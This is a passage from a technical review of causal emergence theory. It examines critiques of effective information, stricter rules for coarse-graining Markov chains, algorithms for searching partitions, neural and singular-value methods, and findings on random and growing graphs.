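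To make the score quick to compute, Klein and Hoel start walkers only on ungrouped nodes and lump all the macro-nodes together when comparing positions. The score therefore leaves out walkers that start inside a block, and it can't detect when a walker is in the wrong macro-node. Klein and Hoel argue that the ungrouped nodes usually reflect the whole network, which seems reasonable for a few small blocks in a large graph but is less safe when one block contains almost every node.

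### When the grouped states behave differently

The philosophers Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to the averaging itself. They borrow an example from the literature on causal models. Total cholesterol combines HDL and LDL, which we can suppose have opposite effects on heart disease. Raising total cholesterol is then an ambiguous intervention, because its effect depends on which kind went up.

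Hoel's recipe removes the ambiguity by stipulation, which is like assuming that raising total cholesterol always raises LDL and HDL equally. Eberhardt and Lee call this ad hoc. In their example, one micro state leaves a caged animal alive and another kills it. If both belong to the same macro state, the recipe averages the two outcomes, and the result is an animal that is half dead.

Eberhardt and Lee searched numerically and found three-state chains in which maximising EI groups states that behave quite differently. In one, the best partition merges two states whose rows of transition probabilities differ by 0.8 in total, where 2 is the largest difference possible. A small shift of probability in one row stops the merger, even though the two states are still more similar to each other than either is to the third. Eberhardt and Lee conclude that EI doesn't follow any intuitive idea of similarity.

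Eberhardt and Lee also use Hoel's variant of the eight-state chain, in which states 1 to 7 have different transition probabilities. For example, state 1 never leads to state 7, but state 4 does with probability 2/7. They argue that grouping all seven states combines quite different causes.

This example seems weaker than Eberhardt and Lee suggest. All seven states lead to {1–7} with certainty, so they have the same effect at the macro level. Setting the system to {1–7} leaves the next state ambiguous, but not the next block. Eberhardt and Lee accept the same principle when they say that a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether the ball is going left or right can use a coarse description of the kick. They want to choose the coarseness of causes and effects separately, whereas Hoel uses one partition for both.

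The objection does apply to a slightly modified version of the first eight-state chain. States 1 to 6 still move at random among states 1 to 7, and state 8 stays put. State 7 now moves to state 8 half the time and otherwise moves like states 1 to 6. The micro EI is 0.571 bits. Of all 4,140 partitions, {1–7}, {8} has the highest EI, at 0.811 bits, so it counts as causal emergence under the theory.

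In this leaky chain, the macro model gives {1–7} a 1/14 probability of leading to state 8, but no single state in the group has that probability. States 1–6 never lead there in one step, and state 7 does so half the time. The "best" description leaves out this difference, which anyone trying to keep the system out of state 8 needs to know.

Klein and Hoel's consistency score doesn't detect the problem. State 8 is the only ungrouped state, and a walker that starts there stays there at both levels, so the score is 0 at every step. Passive observation at the macro level wouldn't reveal the problem either. Each step spreads the remaining walkers evenly over states 1 to 7, so if the population starts evenly spread, the macro model's 1/14 is always correct. The ambiguity matters only to someone who can choose, or already knows, the micro state.

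In the published reviews of Eberhardt and Lee's paper, one referee questioned the cholesterol example. If HDL and LDL had opposite effects, the referee argued, merging them would weaken the causal relation, so the theory wouldn't merge them. That is right when HDL and LDL are the only causes. But in the leaky chain, state 8 differs so much from the rest that isolating it outweighs the loss of state 7.

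### Two steps at once

The other objection concerns time. Suppose an analyst wants a macro model of what the system does over two steps. They could find the best macro model for a single step and run it twice, or they could work out the micro transitions over two steps and then find the best macro model of those. Eberhardt and Lee think the order shouldn't matter, meaning that abstraction (moving to a coarser description) and marginalisation (skipping over the intermediate step) should commute.

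In Hoel's theory, the best macro description can change with the length of the time step. Eberhardt and Lee give a three-state chain in which the best one-step model merges states 1 and 2, while the best two-step model merges nothing, so emergence appears at one time step and not at the other. They say that only very special transition tables avoid this problem. The choice of macro description would then depend on how often the researcher happened to take measurements.

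The best partition may change with the time step, as in the paper's example. Even with a fixed partition, repeating the one-step model may not give the true multi-step probabilities. In the three-node graph with the plain average, running the one-step model twice from A gives a 0.75 chance of being back at A, but the true two-step chance is 0.95.

A macro model that matches the original at every step also matches it after two steps, so requiring consistency removes the numerical mismatch. Stationary weights come close to matching in this graph, with 0.952 against 0.950. But if the search for the highest EI runs again at each time step, it can still choose a different consistent partition each time.

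This may not always be a fault. A description of an hour of weather may need different categories from a description of a minute. Eberhardt and Lee allow for different processes at different time scales, but they want the macro model to stay tied to the micro one, at least at suitably long intervals. The referee who doubted the cholesterol example offered another defence, that Hoel's main target may be a single mechanism with an input and an output rather than an ongoing process. That answers the objection for a logic gate, but it helps less with a brain or a network of random walkers, which are ongoing processes.

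### Does version 2.0 escape?

Jansma and Hoel state that version 2.0 "negates previous mathematical criticisms", citing Eberhardt and Lee as an example. They don't address the objections one by one. The closest they come to an argument is that version 2.0 can find emergence without assuming uniform intervention weights.

In the leaky chain, CP rises from 0.190 at the microscale to 0.811 for the partition {1–7}, {8}, or to 0.371 with inherited weights. Both increases count as emergence under the theory, but the macro model still gives 1/14. Changing the score or the weights across blocks doesn't change the averaging inside a block, so the ambiguity objection still applies.

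The objection about time is harder to judge. Hoel's first presentation of version 2.0 accepted only dynamically consistent macroscales, which would answer part of the objection. Jansma and Hoel claim to escape the criticism, but they dropped this requirement, which would have helped their case most. They say that checking for consistency "did not alter our results in a significant way (data not shown)".

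Their remark may well be true of many of the systems they study. Several have groups of states that the system never leaves, such as separate cycles. Grouping a whole cycle is consistent because every state in it always leads to a state in the same cycle. But in the leaky chain, the requirement makes a large difference. Without the data, readers can't tell how the other cases behave, including the 40-state networks grown with different rules.

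Version 2.0 does address a third complaint. Eberhardt and Lee point out that science describes the same system at many levels, while the original theory selects only the scale with the highest EI. They also suspect that two quite different partitions could tie for the highest EI. Jansma and Hoel assign a contribution to every scale that improves on all the scales below it, so several scales can contribute at once and a tie is no longer a problem.

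### Stricter admission rules

Other researchers start with a rule for which macro descriptions are allowed and treat the score as secondary. The simplest rule, called lumpability, requires that all states in a block have the same probability of moving into any given block. This removes the ambiguity in intervening on a block, because the macro-level transition probabilities are the same whichever state the intervention selects.

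In the leaky chain, the rule excludes {1–7}, {8}. States 7 and 8 must each stay alone, while the analyst can group states 1 to 6 in any way. Apart from the microscale and the single block containing everything, 202 partitions satisfy the rule, and every one of them has a higher EI than the microscale. The chain therefore still shows emergence, but the best CP falls from 0.811 to 0.421, which is the value for {1–6}, {7}, {8}.

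This rule excludes inconsistent models, but among those that remain, EI can still be highest for the wrong one. The partition {1–6}, {7}, {8} has an EI of 0.667 bits, but splitting states 1 to 6 into any two blocks raises it to 0.704 bits. The six states are identical in every respect, so the split means nothing, and 31 such splits tie for the highest EI. EI rises because the second block puts more intervention weight on the states that never leak.

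In *Dynamical independence*, Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth (2023) give a related rule for processes observed over time. A macro-variable is dynamically independent if the micro level's past doesn't help to predict it once we know the macro-variable's own past. The leaky chain fails this test because knowing that the system is in state 7 changes the forecast, however long the macro record is.

*Software in the natural world* defines computational closure as well as the information closure described earlier. The definition builds on computational mechanics, which groups histories into "causal states" when they lead to the same predictions. These states and the transitions between them form the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as its whole past does. A macro level is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-graining of the micro level's machine. Similarly, a programmer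 can follow software without tracking the voltages underneath.

All these rules can be too permissive. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* points out that collapsing every state into one block is perfectly consistent but useless. It therefore requires a coarse-graining to be consistent and also to improve some chosen property, such as effective information (EI). An error in the dynamics can disqualify a coarse-graining, but a small error is not evidence of emergence.

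The paper also allows approximate closure, with a tolerance for the worst error over all the micro states considered. In the leaky chain under {1–7}, {8}, the worst case is state 7, where the macro probability is 1/14 and the true probability is 1/2, an error of 0.43. The analyst could instead minimize the worst error by setting the macro probability to 1/4, which is off by 0.25 for every state in the block. EI is then only 0.549 bits, below the microscale's 0.571, so the same partition no longer shows emergence, at least under the first version of the theory. CP would still show a gain.

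A second requirement is that the macro state predict the micro state to a chosen accuracy, so that it can stand in for the states it summarises. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* credits this requirement to earlier work on causal emergence. A usable coarse-graining needs small errors in both directions.

We can measure both errors in bits for the three versions of the eight-state chain, using the partition {1–7}, {8} and weighting the micro states equally. The upward error is how much a forecast of the next block improves when we know the exact current micro state instead of only its block. The downward error is how much a forecast of the next micro state worsens when we know only the current block instead of the exact micro state.

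| Chain | Micro EI | Macro EI | Upward error | Downward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 1–7 identical | 0.544 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States 1–7 with unequal rows | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| State 7 leaks into state 8 | 0.571 | 0.811 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three chains show causal emergence under the original theory. The grouping passes both tests in the first chain, fails only the downward test in the second, and fails both in the third. A downward tolerance of 0.1 bits would rule out the grouping in the second chain, which is a serious drawback if the analyst only cares about avoiding state 8. The upward test seems better suited to a claim about macro causes and macro effects, and the downward test to a claim that the macro model can replace the micro one.

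### Emergence in the system or in the description

Even perfect consistency in a macro model does not determine what kind of emergence the model shows. Dewhurst (2020) argues in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that the coarse description gives people better explanations and predictions but the system has no additional causal powers.

Part of his argument concerns the account of causation behind EI. Hoel's measure relies on interventions, and the best-known philosophical version of that approach, James Woodward's, is meant to explain how scientists explain and control things, not to establish what powers exist at each level. A higher EI therefore shows that macro interventions have more predictable results, given the groups the analyst has chosen.

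Hoel accepts that the microscale fixes every macro model, which philosophers call supervenience, so anyone who sets the macro state must also set some micro state. Dewhurst connects this to the worry about "fat-handed" interventions, which change more than one thing at once. He says that if the macro level really had extra causal power, the same intervention should show a matching change at the micro level, but only the description has changed.

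Dewhurst doesn't think this makes the result trivial. He compares it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns", regularities that a coarse description captures more efficiently than a complete list of details. People choose descriptions for their own purposes, but which description is more efficient is an objective matter. Dewhurst also offers Hoel a possible reply. If causation is nothing more than patterns of information, the weak kind of emergence may be all the higher-level causation anyone could want.

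The epistemic reading makes the averaging easier to defend, since an investigator who doesn't know which micro state an intervention will produce has to average over the possibilities. But Eberhardt and Lee note that investigators should then be free to use what they know, so those who know different things could reach different macro models. In the leaky chain, suppose an investigator has reason to think that setting {1–7} is likely to produce state 7. If they put that probability above about 46%, the macro EI drops below the microscale's 0.571 bits and the emergence disappears.

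A lumpable partition avoids this dependence, because every way of realising a macro state has the same macro effects. The investigators can disagree about the micro states and still arrive at the same macro model. A gain found in a lumpable partition therefore seems a better candidate for a real pattern in Dewhurst's sense than a gain that depends on averaging over states with different effects. It would still be a fact about how well a description works, and neither EI nor CP gives a reason to count it as a new causal power.

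## Searching among the possible partitions

After choosing which descriptions to allow, an analyst must find the best one. A computer can score all 4,140 partitions of the eight-state chains in a fraction of a second. Larger systems have far too many partitions to score every one, so researchers use shortcuts, and two shortcuts can give different answers for the same network.

### How quickly the number grows

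The number of ways to divide n states into blocks is the nth Bell number, which we can calculate from the earlier ones. For five states, we can group the partitions by how many of the other four states are outside state 5's block. If none are, there is 1 partition. If one is, there are 4 choices for it, which gives 4 partitions. If two are, there are 6 possible pairs and 2 ways to partition each, which gives 12. If three are, there are 4 possible triples and 5 ways to partition each, which gives 20. If all four are, there are 15 ways to partition them. The total is 52.

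| States | Partitions | Time to score them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | Almost none |
| 8 | 4,140 | 0.004 seconds |
| 10 | 115,975 | 0.1 seconds |
| 16 | 10.5 billion | 3 hours |
| 20 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 1.6 years |
| 40 | 1.6 × 10³⁵ | 5 × 10²¹ years |

For a network of interacting units, the size of the search depends on whether the analyst groups units or joint states. Four on/off units can be grouped in only 15 ways, but their 16 joint states can be grouped in about 10.5 billion ways.

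A middle course lets each macro-unit summarise the units in its own block by any rule. A block of two units has four joint states and so 15 possible summaries, while a block of three has 4,140 possible summaries. If the four units form at least two blocks, this gives at most 34,171 descriptions.

Most searches over units are narrower still, because they fix the rule in advance and vary only the groups. Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, argue that a search should cover all rules, because there is no reason to prefer one to another. This makes sense for finding the highest score, but many of the extra descriptions mix the units in ways that would be hard to interpret.

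### Merging pairs of nodes

Graphs have as many states as nodes, so a graph of 100 nodes has more than 10¹¹⁵ partitions. In *Finding the right scale of a network*, Griebenow, Klein and Hoel (2019) describe three ways to search them. One is the greedy algorithm that Klein and Hoel had already used.

1. Take a node and list its Markov blanket, meaning the nodes that link to it, the nodes it links to, and any other nodes that link to those.
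2. Merge the node with one from the list and compute the EI of the resulting smaller graph.
3. If EI has risen, keep the merger and add the partner's own blanket to the list. If not, undo it.
4. When the list runs out, go on to the next node, leaving out any partner that already belongs to a macro-node.

The algorithm works perfectly on the original eight-state chain. Every merger among states 1 to 7 raises EI, in any order, until they form a single block. State 8 links only to itself, so it is in no other state's blanket and the algorithm never tests merging it.

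In less tidy graphs, the partition can depend on which node the algorithm starts from and the order in which it visits the rest. A node that joins an early macro-node isn't available to a later one that might have suited it better, and the algorithm never splits a block once it has formed.

The search also takes a lot of computation. It tries up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each trial takes a number of steps proportional to n², so the total grows as n⁴. Doubling the number of nodes multiplies the work by about 16.

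Searching only within each node's blanket reduces the number of merges to try. Griebenow and colleagues justify this by saying that merging two nodes outside each other's blankets can't increase EI, but it sometimes can. Suppose a graph has two cycles of four nodes, in which each node always leads to the next. Each cycle also has an entry node that sends a walker to one of its four members at random. The two entry nodes have no link and no shared target, so neither is in the other's blanket. The EI of this ten-node graph is 2.6 bits. Merging the entry nodes with a plain average of their outputs raises it to 2.67 bits, because it leaves one noisy cause instead of two.

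This graph has better mergers inside the blankets, so the restriction does little harm, but it is one more approximation in the search.

### Comparing nodes by their eigenvectors

The spectral method of Griebenow and colleagues looks for groups of nodes in one pass instead of testing merger after merger. It begins with the eigenvectors of the TPM, which are patterns of values across the nodes that the matrix only rescales. The factor by which it rescales each pattern is the eigenvalue. The steps are:

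1. Compute all the eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
2. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 0, and multiply the others by their eigenvalues.
3. Describe each node by its entries in the eigenvectors that are left.
4. Measure the distance between two nodes by the angle between their descriptions (the cosine distance), and set it to infinity if they are outside each other's blankets.
5. Run OPTICS, a standard clustering algorithm, to group nodes that are close together.
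6. Repeat the clustering for a range of distance thresholds and keep the one with the highest EI.

In a star graph, for example, one hub links to every leaf with equal probability, and every leaf links back to the hub. All but two of the eigenvalues are 0. After the discarding and weighting, every leaf has the description (1, 1) and the hub has (1, −1), up to a common factor. The distance is 0 between any two leaves and 1 between a leaf and the hub, so any threshold between those values groups the leaves together and keeps the hub separate. With eight nodes, this grouping raises EI from 0.544 bits to 1 bit, the same values as in the eight-state chain.

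Griebenow and colleagues explain why zero eigenvalues are discarded in terms of degeneracy. If two different distributions of walkers lead to the same distribution one step later, the transition matrix maps the difference between them to 0. A star of n nodes has n − 2 independent differences of this kind, while random graphs, which rarely show causal emergence, almost never have any.

The number of steps grows as n³. Griebenow and colleagues say the distance threshold is hard to choose beforehand because the best value depends on the graph. Sweeping over many thresholds solves this, but the method then reports the best of several attempts.

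### Gradient descent on soft groups

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, improves a solution by many small adjustments. It can't work directly on a partition, because a node can't be partly in a macro-node. Griebenow and colleagues therefore let each node belong to several macro-nodes with different probabilities. EI then changes smoothly with the probabilities, and the algorithm can adjust them until each node belongs to one macro-node.

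The probabilities start at random values, so two runs on the same graph can end with different partitions. The result also depends on the size and maximum number of adjustments. In theory, computation grows as n³, as it does for the spectral method, but in practice gradient descent was much slower at every reasonable graph size.

### The 2019 comparison

Griebenow and colleagues compared the three methods on graphs of 150 nodes grown by preferential attachment. In these graphs, each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links, and a parameter α sets the strength of this tendency. Every method used macro-nodes with stationary weights.

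The greedy, spectral and gradient descent methods could all detect causal emergence. The first two found about the same amount, and gradient descent found less in the subtler cases. On larger graphs, the spectral method found slightly more than the greedy one, and gradient descent again found the least. Griebenow and colleagues also tried an evolutionary algorithm but left it out because it did much worse.

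The methods differed much more in speed. The spectral method was several orders of magnitude faster, and its running time stayed nearly constant as α changed. The greedy and gradient methods slowed down when α was between 1 and 2, where the best description has many macro-nodes of different sizes. They were much faster on graphs whose best description was close to the microscale or to a single large macro-node.

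Griebenow and colleagues say a brute-force search is impossible at this size, so nobody knows the true maximum for these graphs. The comparison shows which method found more, but not how much they all missed. The agreement between the greedy and spectral results is mildly reassuring, but both methods leave out mergers outside the blankets. A better test would run all three methods on ten-node graphs, where a computer can find the true maximum almost instantly.

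### When no single merger helps

A search that keeps only mergers that raise the score can fail even on a small system. Jansma and Hoel build Markov chains out of cycles in which each state leads back to itself with probability 0.2 and to the next state with probability 0.8. They chose cycles because a cycle becomes simpler only when all its states are merged into a single state that leads to itself.

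For two cycles of four states each, CP is 0.759 at the microscale and rises to 1 when each cycle is grouped into a block. But all 28 possible first mergers lower CP. The table shows a search that makes the best available merger at every step, even when that lowers CP.

| Blocks | Groups formed so far | CP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 0.759 |
| 7 | {1, 2} | 0.718 |
| 6 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.689 |
| 5 | {1–4} | 0.751 |
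| 4 | {1–4}, {5, 6} | 0.668 |
| 3 | {1–4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} | 0.592 |
| 2 | {1–4}, {5–8} | 1 |

An algorithm that stops when CP no longer rises would stop at the first row and find no emergence, while one that continues to the end would find the full gain of 0.241.

This matters for a shortcut Hoel suggests for large systems, which is to coarse-grain along a path until the gains become negligible. He warns that such a search can stop too early, and recommends a small threshold or allowing many steps before stopping. Here no threshold above 0 would help, because CP stays below its starting value throughout the first five steps.

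Hoel also proposes a way to estimate the gain without a search. The gain can't exceed 1 minus the micro CP, and he suggests that many systems come close to this limit. The two cycles and the original eight-state chain reach it exactly. For the leaky chain, in which state 7 sometimes leads to state 8, the limit is 0.810, but the largest gain from any partition is 0.621, or 0.231 if the partition has to be lumpable. The estimate also doesn't show which states to group.

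### Giving every scale its share

Jansma and Hoel want more than the best partition, because they hold that several scales of a system can contribute at once. For a system small enough to check completely, their method computes the CP of every partition and then compares each with all the finer partitions that lead to it by further merging:

ΔCP of a partition = its CP − the highest CP of any finer partition

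The microscale has nothing below it, so its contribution is its own CP. Jansma and Hoel's emergent hierarchy includes only partitions with a positive ΔCP. In one five-state example with a source, a two-state cycle and two sinks, only 5 of the 52 partitions have a positive ΔCP. The partition into source, cycle and sinks contributes the most.

The original eight-state chain has a much larger hierarchy, because all 876 partitions that keep state 8 alone improve on everything below them. A partition with seven blocks contributes 0.030. The contribution rises as blocks are merged, through 0.041, 0.059, 0.095 and 0.174 to 0.421 for {1–7}, {8}. The contributions along any path from bottom to top, including the microscale's 0.181, add up to 1.

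Summed over all the partitions, however, the ΔCP contributions come to about 67, because many partitions are equally good and the improvement they share is counted in full for each one. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions don't generally sum to the maximum CP, and they mostly report averages for each number of blocks, which avoids the problem. Readers should be careful with claims about a system's total emergence that rely on adding up ΔCP.

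A system whose contributions lie mainly near the coarsest level is "top-heavy" in their terms, and one whose contributions lie near the microscale is "bottom-heavy". To study this in networks of 40 nodes, where a complete search is out of the question, Jansma and Hoel use a branching version of the greedy search:

1. From the current partition, score every possible merger of two blocks and keep the best few (three by default).
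2. From each of these, go on making the best available merger until only one block is left, and record the CP of every partition on the way.
3. Move to the best merger from step 1 and repeat until the current partition has only one block.
4. Calculate ΔCP as before, but only among the recorded partitions.

This search continues even when CP falls, so it gets past the dip in the two-cycle example. For 40 nodes, it scores about 314,000 candidate mergers and records fewer than 2,400 of the 1.6 × 10³⁵ possible partitions.

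### How a sample can exaggerate a contribution

Leaving partitions out has a predictable effect on ΔCP. The calculation subtracts the highest CP among the finer partitions, and the highest value in a sample can't be greater than the highest value overall. So the search may subtract too little, but it can never subtract too much. For every partition it records:

ΔCP from the sample ≥ true ΔCP

A six-state chain shows how large the error can be. States 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle in which each state is equally likely to stay put or move to the next. States 4, 5 and 6 form a cycle in which each state always moves to the next. The micro CP is 0.807, and all the noise is in the first cycle. Grouping states 1 to 3 and leaving the others separate removes the noise and raises CP to 1. Grouping the second cycle as well leaves CP at 1, so the two-block partition {1–3}, {4–6} has a true ΔCP of 0.

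If the sample contained the two-block partition and the microscale but nothing in between, the same calculation would give {1–3}, {4–6} a ΔCP of 0.193. That is the whole improvement, credited to a scale that adds nothing. (The branching search would not make this mistake on such a small system, because merging the noisy states is the best move from the start.)

The error always attributes some of a finer partition's contribution to a coarser one, so it makes a system look more top-heavy than it is. The search also misses some partitions that make contributions of their own, so the total isn't necessarily too high. Jansma and Hoel set the number of branches at three by default. Repeating the calculation with more branches would show whether the sample is large enough, because each recorded partition's ΔCP can only stay the same or fall as the sample grows.

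Ties between partitions can also mislead a search. In the six-state chain, two partitions reach the maximum CP of 1. Hoel's rule for a single path is to choose the one with more blocks, here {1–3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, because merging further gains nothing. A search that found only the coarser partition would give the correct gain but the wrong scale.

### Learning the map with a neural network

All these methods need a known TPM. Zhang and Liu's Neural Information Squeezer instead works from time-series data, in which the variables may be continuous and the transition probabilities are unknown. It trains a neural network to find the coarse-graining map.

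Suppose a recording has p numbers at each time step and the analyst wants a macro-state of q numbers. The first part of the network transforms the p numbers into p others with an exactly reversible function, then keeps q of them as the macro-state and discards the rest. A second part predicts the next macro-state from the present one. The first part then runs backwards, with random numbers in place of the discarded ones, to turn this prediction into a prediction of the next micro-state.

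A network that searches directly for the map with the highest EI could succeed without learning anything. Zhang and Liu give the example of a map that turns every micro-state into the number 1. The macro-state then never changes, so copying it to the next step predicts it perfectly.

With a discrete TPM, a single block has an EI of 0, so this wouldn't work. But in the continuous version, the analyst calculates EI by setting the macro-variable to values spread evenly over a wide range. The copying rule returns each value unchanged, so its EI is large, even though the real system only produces the value 1.

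Zhang and Liu block such solutions with an accuracy constraint, which requires the predicted next micro-state to be within a chosen error of the actual one. A macro-state that is always 1 carries no information for that prediction, so it fails the constraint unless the system is unpredictable anyway.

Training has two stages. First, with q fixed, the network learns to predict the micro-state as well as it can. The analyst then repeats this for each value of q and chooses the one with the highest EI per dimension. Zhang and Liu divide EI by the number of variables because it otherwise depends on that number. Taking the difference in EI per dimension between the micro and macro levels also cancels the width of the intervention range.

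They tested the method on data from the original eight-state chain. It did best with a single macro-variable, whose values fell into two clusters, one for states 1 to 7 and one for state 8. Hoel had found the same partition by checking every possibility, but this method found it without any information about which states to group. On a network of four on/off units, the method sorted the 16 joint states into the same four macro-states that Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi had reported in 2013.

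In Hoel's variant of the chain, the same grouping loses predictive information, so whether it passes the constraint would depend on how much error the analyst tolerates.

Dividing EI by the number of variables means that the average rises whenever a macro description drops a below-average variable, much as CP can rise because its divisor falls. Suppose a system has two independent variables, one with an EI of 3 bits and one with an EI of 1 bit. Its EI per dimension is 2 bits. A macro description that keeps only the first variable has 3 bits per dimension, which counts as causal emergence, although its total EI has fallen from 4 bits to 3. Here too, the accuracy constraint prevents the network from dropping a variable that matters for prediction, but lets it drop one that is mostly noise.

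Zhang and Liu also mention that the method works only on small data sets, assumes that prediction errors follow one of two simple distributions, and stores the grouping rule in a network that is hard to interpret.

### The successor and its threshold

The first version maximises EI only when it compares values of q, not during training, which Yuan and colleagues call one of its biggest problems. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor, NIS+, that maximises EI during training. NIS+ adds a network that works backwards from the next macro-state to the present one. If that network succeeds, different macro-states must lead to different next states, so the macro dynamics have little degeneracy. It also gives more weight to rarely visited macro-states, to imitate interventions that set every macro-state equally often.

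Yang and colleagues kept the accuracy constraint in their experiments, accepting a result only if the average prediction error was at most 0.3 times the standard deviation of the data. They chose 0.3 empirically, because the relation between error and noise changed noticeably beyond it.

One test used a simulated epidemic. The true state was two numbers, the shares of healthy and infected people, and the network received four noisy copies of them. The method detected causal emergence at low noise but none at very high noise. In the high-noise case, however, the prediction error was far above the limit, and Yang and colleagues say such results aren't reliable. A finding of no emergence from this method may therefore mean only that the network failed to learn the system.

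The number of macro-variables can also change the result. Yang and colleagues analysed brain scans of 830 people watching the same film clip, after reducing each scan from roughly 140,000 measurements to 100. The degree of emergence was highest with one macro-variable. With 27 it was negative, although predictions several steps ahead were better with 27 than with one, which Yang and colleagues attributed to overfitting. In scans of people at rest, the degree of emergence was highest with seven.

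They trained each model ten times on these data and reported the spread of results. The older version's results with a single macro-variable varied considerably between runs, even though it also identified one as the best number. Repeated training seems the least an analyst should do, since a single run can't show how much the result depends on the random start.

Yang and colleagues also used the learned macro-variable to calculate Ψ, which can be computed only for a macro-variable the analyst supplies. For a simulated flock of 16 birds, Ψ was strongly negative throughout, while NIS+ indicated emergence. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because a negative Ψ is inconclusive and the network had searched for a macro-variable with a high EI rather than a high Ψ.

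### Avoiding the partition altogether

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, propose to measure emergence without choosing a partition. They use the singular values of the TPM, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks its inputs in n perpendicular directions. A singular value of 0 means that the next state retains no trace of the input in that direction.

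Γ, the sum of the singular values, is at most n. It reaches n only if each state leads with certainty to a different successor, which is also when CP is 1. Zhang and colleagues call this dynamical reversibility, because one could then work out the previous state exactly from the present one.

If r of the n singular values are above 0 and r is less than n, they say that clear causal emergence occurs. Its degree is:

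ΔΓ = Γ/r − Γ/n

ΔΓ is the average of the nonzero singular values minus the average of all the singular values. In the original eight-state chain, two singular values are 1 and the other six are 0, so ΔΓ is 2/2 − 2/8 = 0.75. The calculation also gives the correct number of macro-states, two, without a search.

Zhang and colleagues present this as equivalent to maximising EI, and in many simulated matrices the logarithm of Γ rises and falls with EI. They also prove that EI lies between log Γ − log n and 2 log Γ, but these limits are wide. For the eight-state chain, they place EI between −2 and 2 bits, and the true value is 0.544 bits.

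The two methods also disagree in some cases. The chain of two classes of four, where each state moves at random within its class, has the same singular values as the eight-state chain and so the same ΔΓ of 0.75. EI shows no gain for this chain, though CP does. A two-state coin toss has singular values of 1 and 0, so it counts as clear emergence with a ΔΓ of 0.5. Neither EI nor CP detects emergence here, because both rows of the TPM are identical. The singular values correspond to a description with one state that leads to itself with certainty, which is the trivial solution that the accuracy constraint is meant to exclude.

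Zhang and colleagues note that Γ and EI differ when all rows are identical and regard the extra detail in Γ as an advantage. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* treats the two measures as suited to different questions, which fits these examples better than treating them as equivalent.

The size of ΔΓ is also hard to interpret, because it can exceed the gain from coarse-graining. For the six AND gates, Zhang and colleagues report a Γ of 20.39 over 64 states, with eight singular values above 0. Those eight average 2.55 and all 64 average 0.32, so ΔΓ is 2.23. When Zhang and colleagues coarse-grained the system, the average rose from 0.32 to 1, the maximum for any TPM, which is a gain of only 0.68. ΔΓ is larger because of degeneracy. When k states, and no others, all lead to the same successor, they produce a singular value of √k.

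### What the singular values still depend on

Clear emergence requires some singular values to be exactly 0, and a little noise is enough to make them nonzero. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the TPM of a 16-state network, they had to choose a threshold, ε, and ignore every singular value below it. They set ε at 0.2 because the values dropped sharply there. Four singular values remained, and the degree of emergence was 0.69, compared with 0.75 without noise.

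The drop in singular values isn't always in a helpful place. The two cycles of four states, for example, have singular values of 1 (twice), 0.825 (four times) and 0.6 (twice).

| Threshold ε | Singular values kept | Degree of emergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 |

The widest gap between singular values is from 0.825 to 0.6, which suggests six macro-states, but the partition that raises CP to 1 has only two. An analyst who already knew the best partition would choose 0.9, but would not need the singular values to find that partition.

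The degree of emergence also depends on the choice of exponent. Zhang and colleagues define a family of measures in which each singular value is first raised to a power α between 0 and 2, and they usually take α = 1. (This α is unrelated to the one for preferential attachment.) For the two cycles with a threshold of 0.9, the degree of emergence is 0.10 at α = 0.5, 0.19 at α = 1 and 0.26 at α = 1.5. The exponent can't affect whether clear emergence occurs, because that depends only on how many singular values are 0.

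Hoel has adapted the method as a shortcut for his second theory, and he reports that it can distinguish systems whose gains lie at different scales. It seems useful as a first check before a longer search, especially for graphs with hundreds of nodes.

The singular values depend on the choice of micro-units because they come from the TPM, although Zhang and colleagues call the result an intrinsic and objective property of the dynamics because its definition involves no coarse-graining. The point that moves in steps of 1/8 and never leaves its own half of the line shows this dependence. With eight bins, all eight singular values are 1, so there is no emergence. With four bins, the point is equally likely to stay in its bin or move to the other bin in the same half. The singular values are then 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the same movement counts as clear causal emergence with a degree of 0.5.

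## What has been found in simulated and real graphs

Klein and Hoel developed the greedy search for a study of simulated graphs and real networks. They found almost no causal emergence in random graphs. In graphs that grow by adding nodes, causal emergence appeared only when a few nodes attracted most of the links. Among real networks, it was greater in biological networks than in technological ones. Later studies repeated parts of this work with other searches and, in 2025, with the second version of the theory.

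### Random graphs and growing graphs

In an Erdős–Rényi graph with N nodes, each pair of nodes is linked with the same probability p. A walker can move to about pN nodes next, and walkers starting from every node spread evenly over the graph. EI is therefore about log₂ N − log₂ pN, which equals −log₂ p. With p = 0.02, EI is about 5.64 bits whether the graph has 1,000 or 100,000 nodes.

Klein and Hoel found a little emergence in random graphs sparse enough to break into small tree-like pieces. It vanished well before the nodes averaged one link each. In a denser graph, merging nodes usually adds noise. For example, in a random graph of 1,000 nodes with 20 links each, two nodes share only 0.4 of a neighbour on average, so a macro-node made from them leads to about 40 nodes instead of 20.

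The growing graphs used preferential attachment, in which a higher α makes new nodes more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Each new node added one link, so every graph was a tree. Klein and Hoel found essentially no causal emergence when α was below 1. It appeared above 1 and was greatest between 1.5 and 3. Above 3, almost all the nodes ended up in a single macro-node.

Griebenow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 graphs of 150 nodes for each value of α. They also found significant emergence only above α = 1, but the coarsest description already dominated above α = 2. The threshold at 1 therefore seems better supported than the upper end of the range.

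We can see why hubs matter by merging two leaves, which are nodes whose only link is to the same hub. Let s be the sum of the probabilities of moving to the hub from every other node. In a large graph with a busy hub, the merger raises EI roughly when

log₂ s > log₂ N − EI

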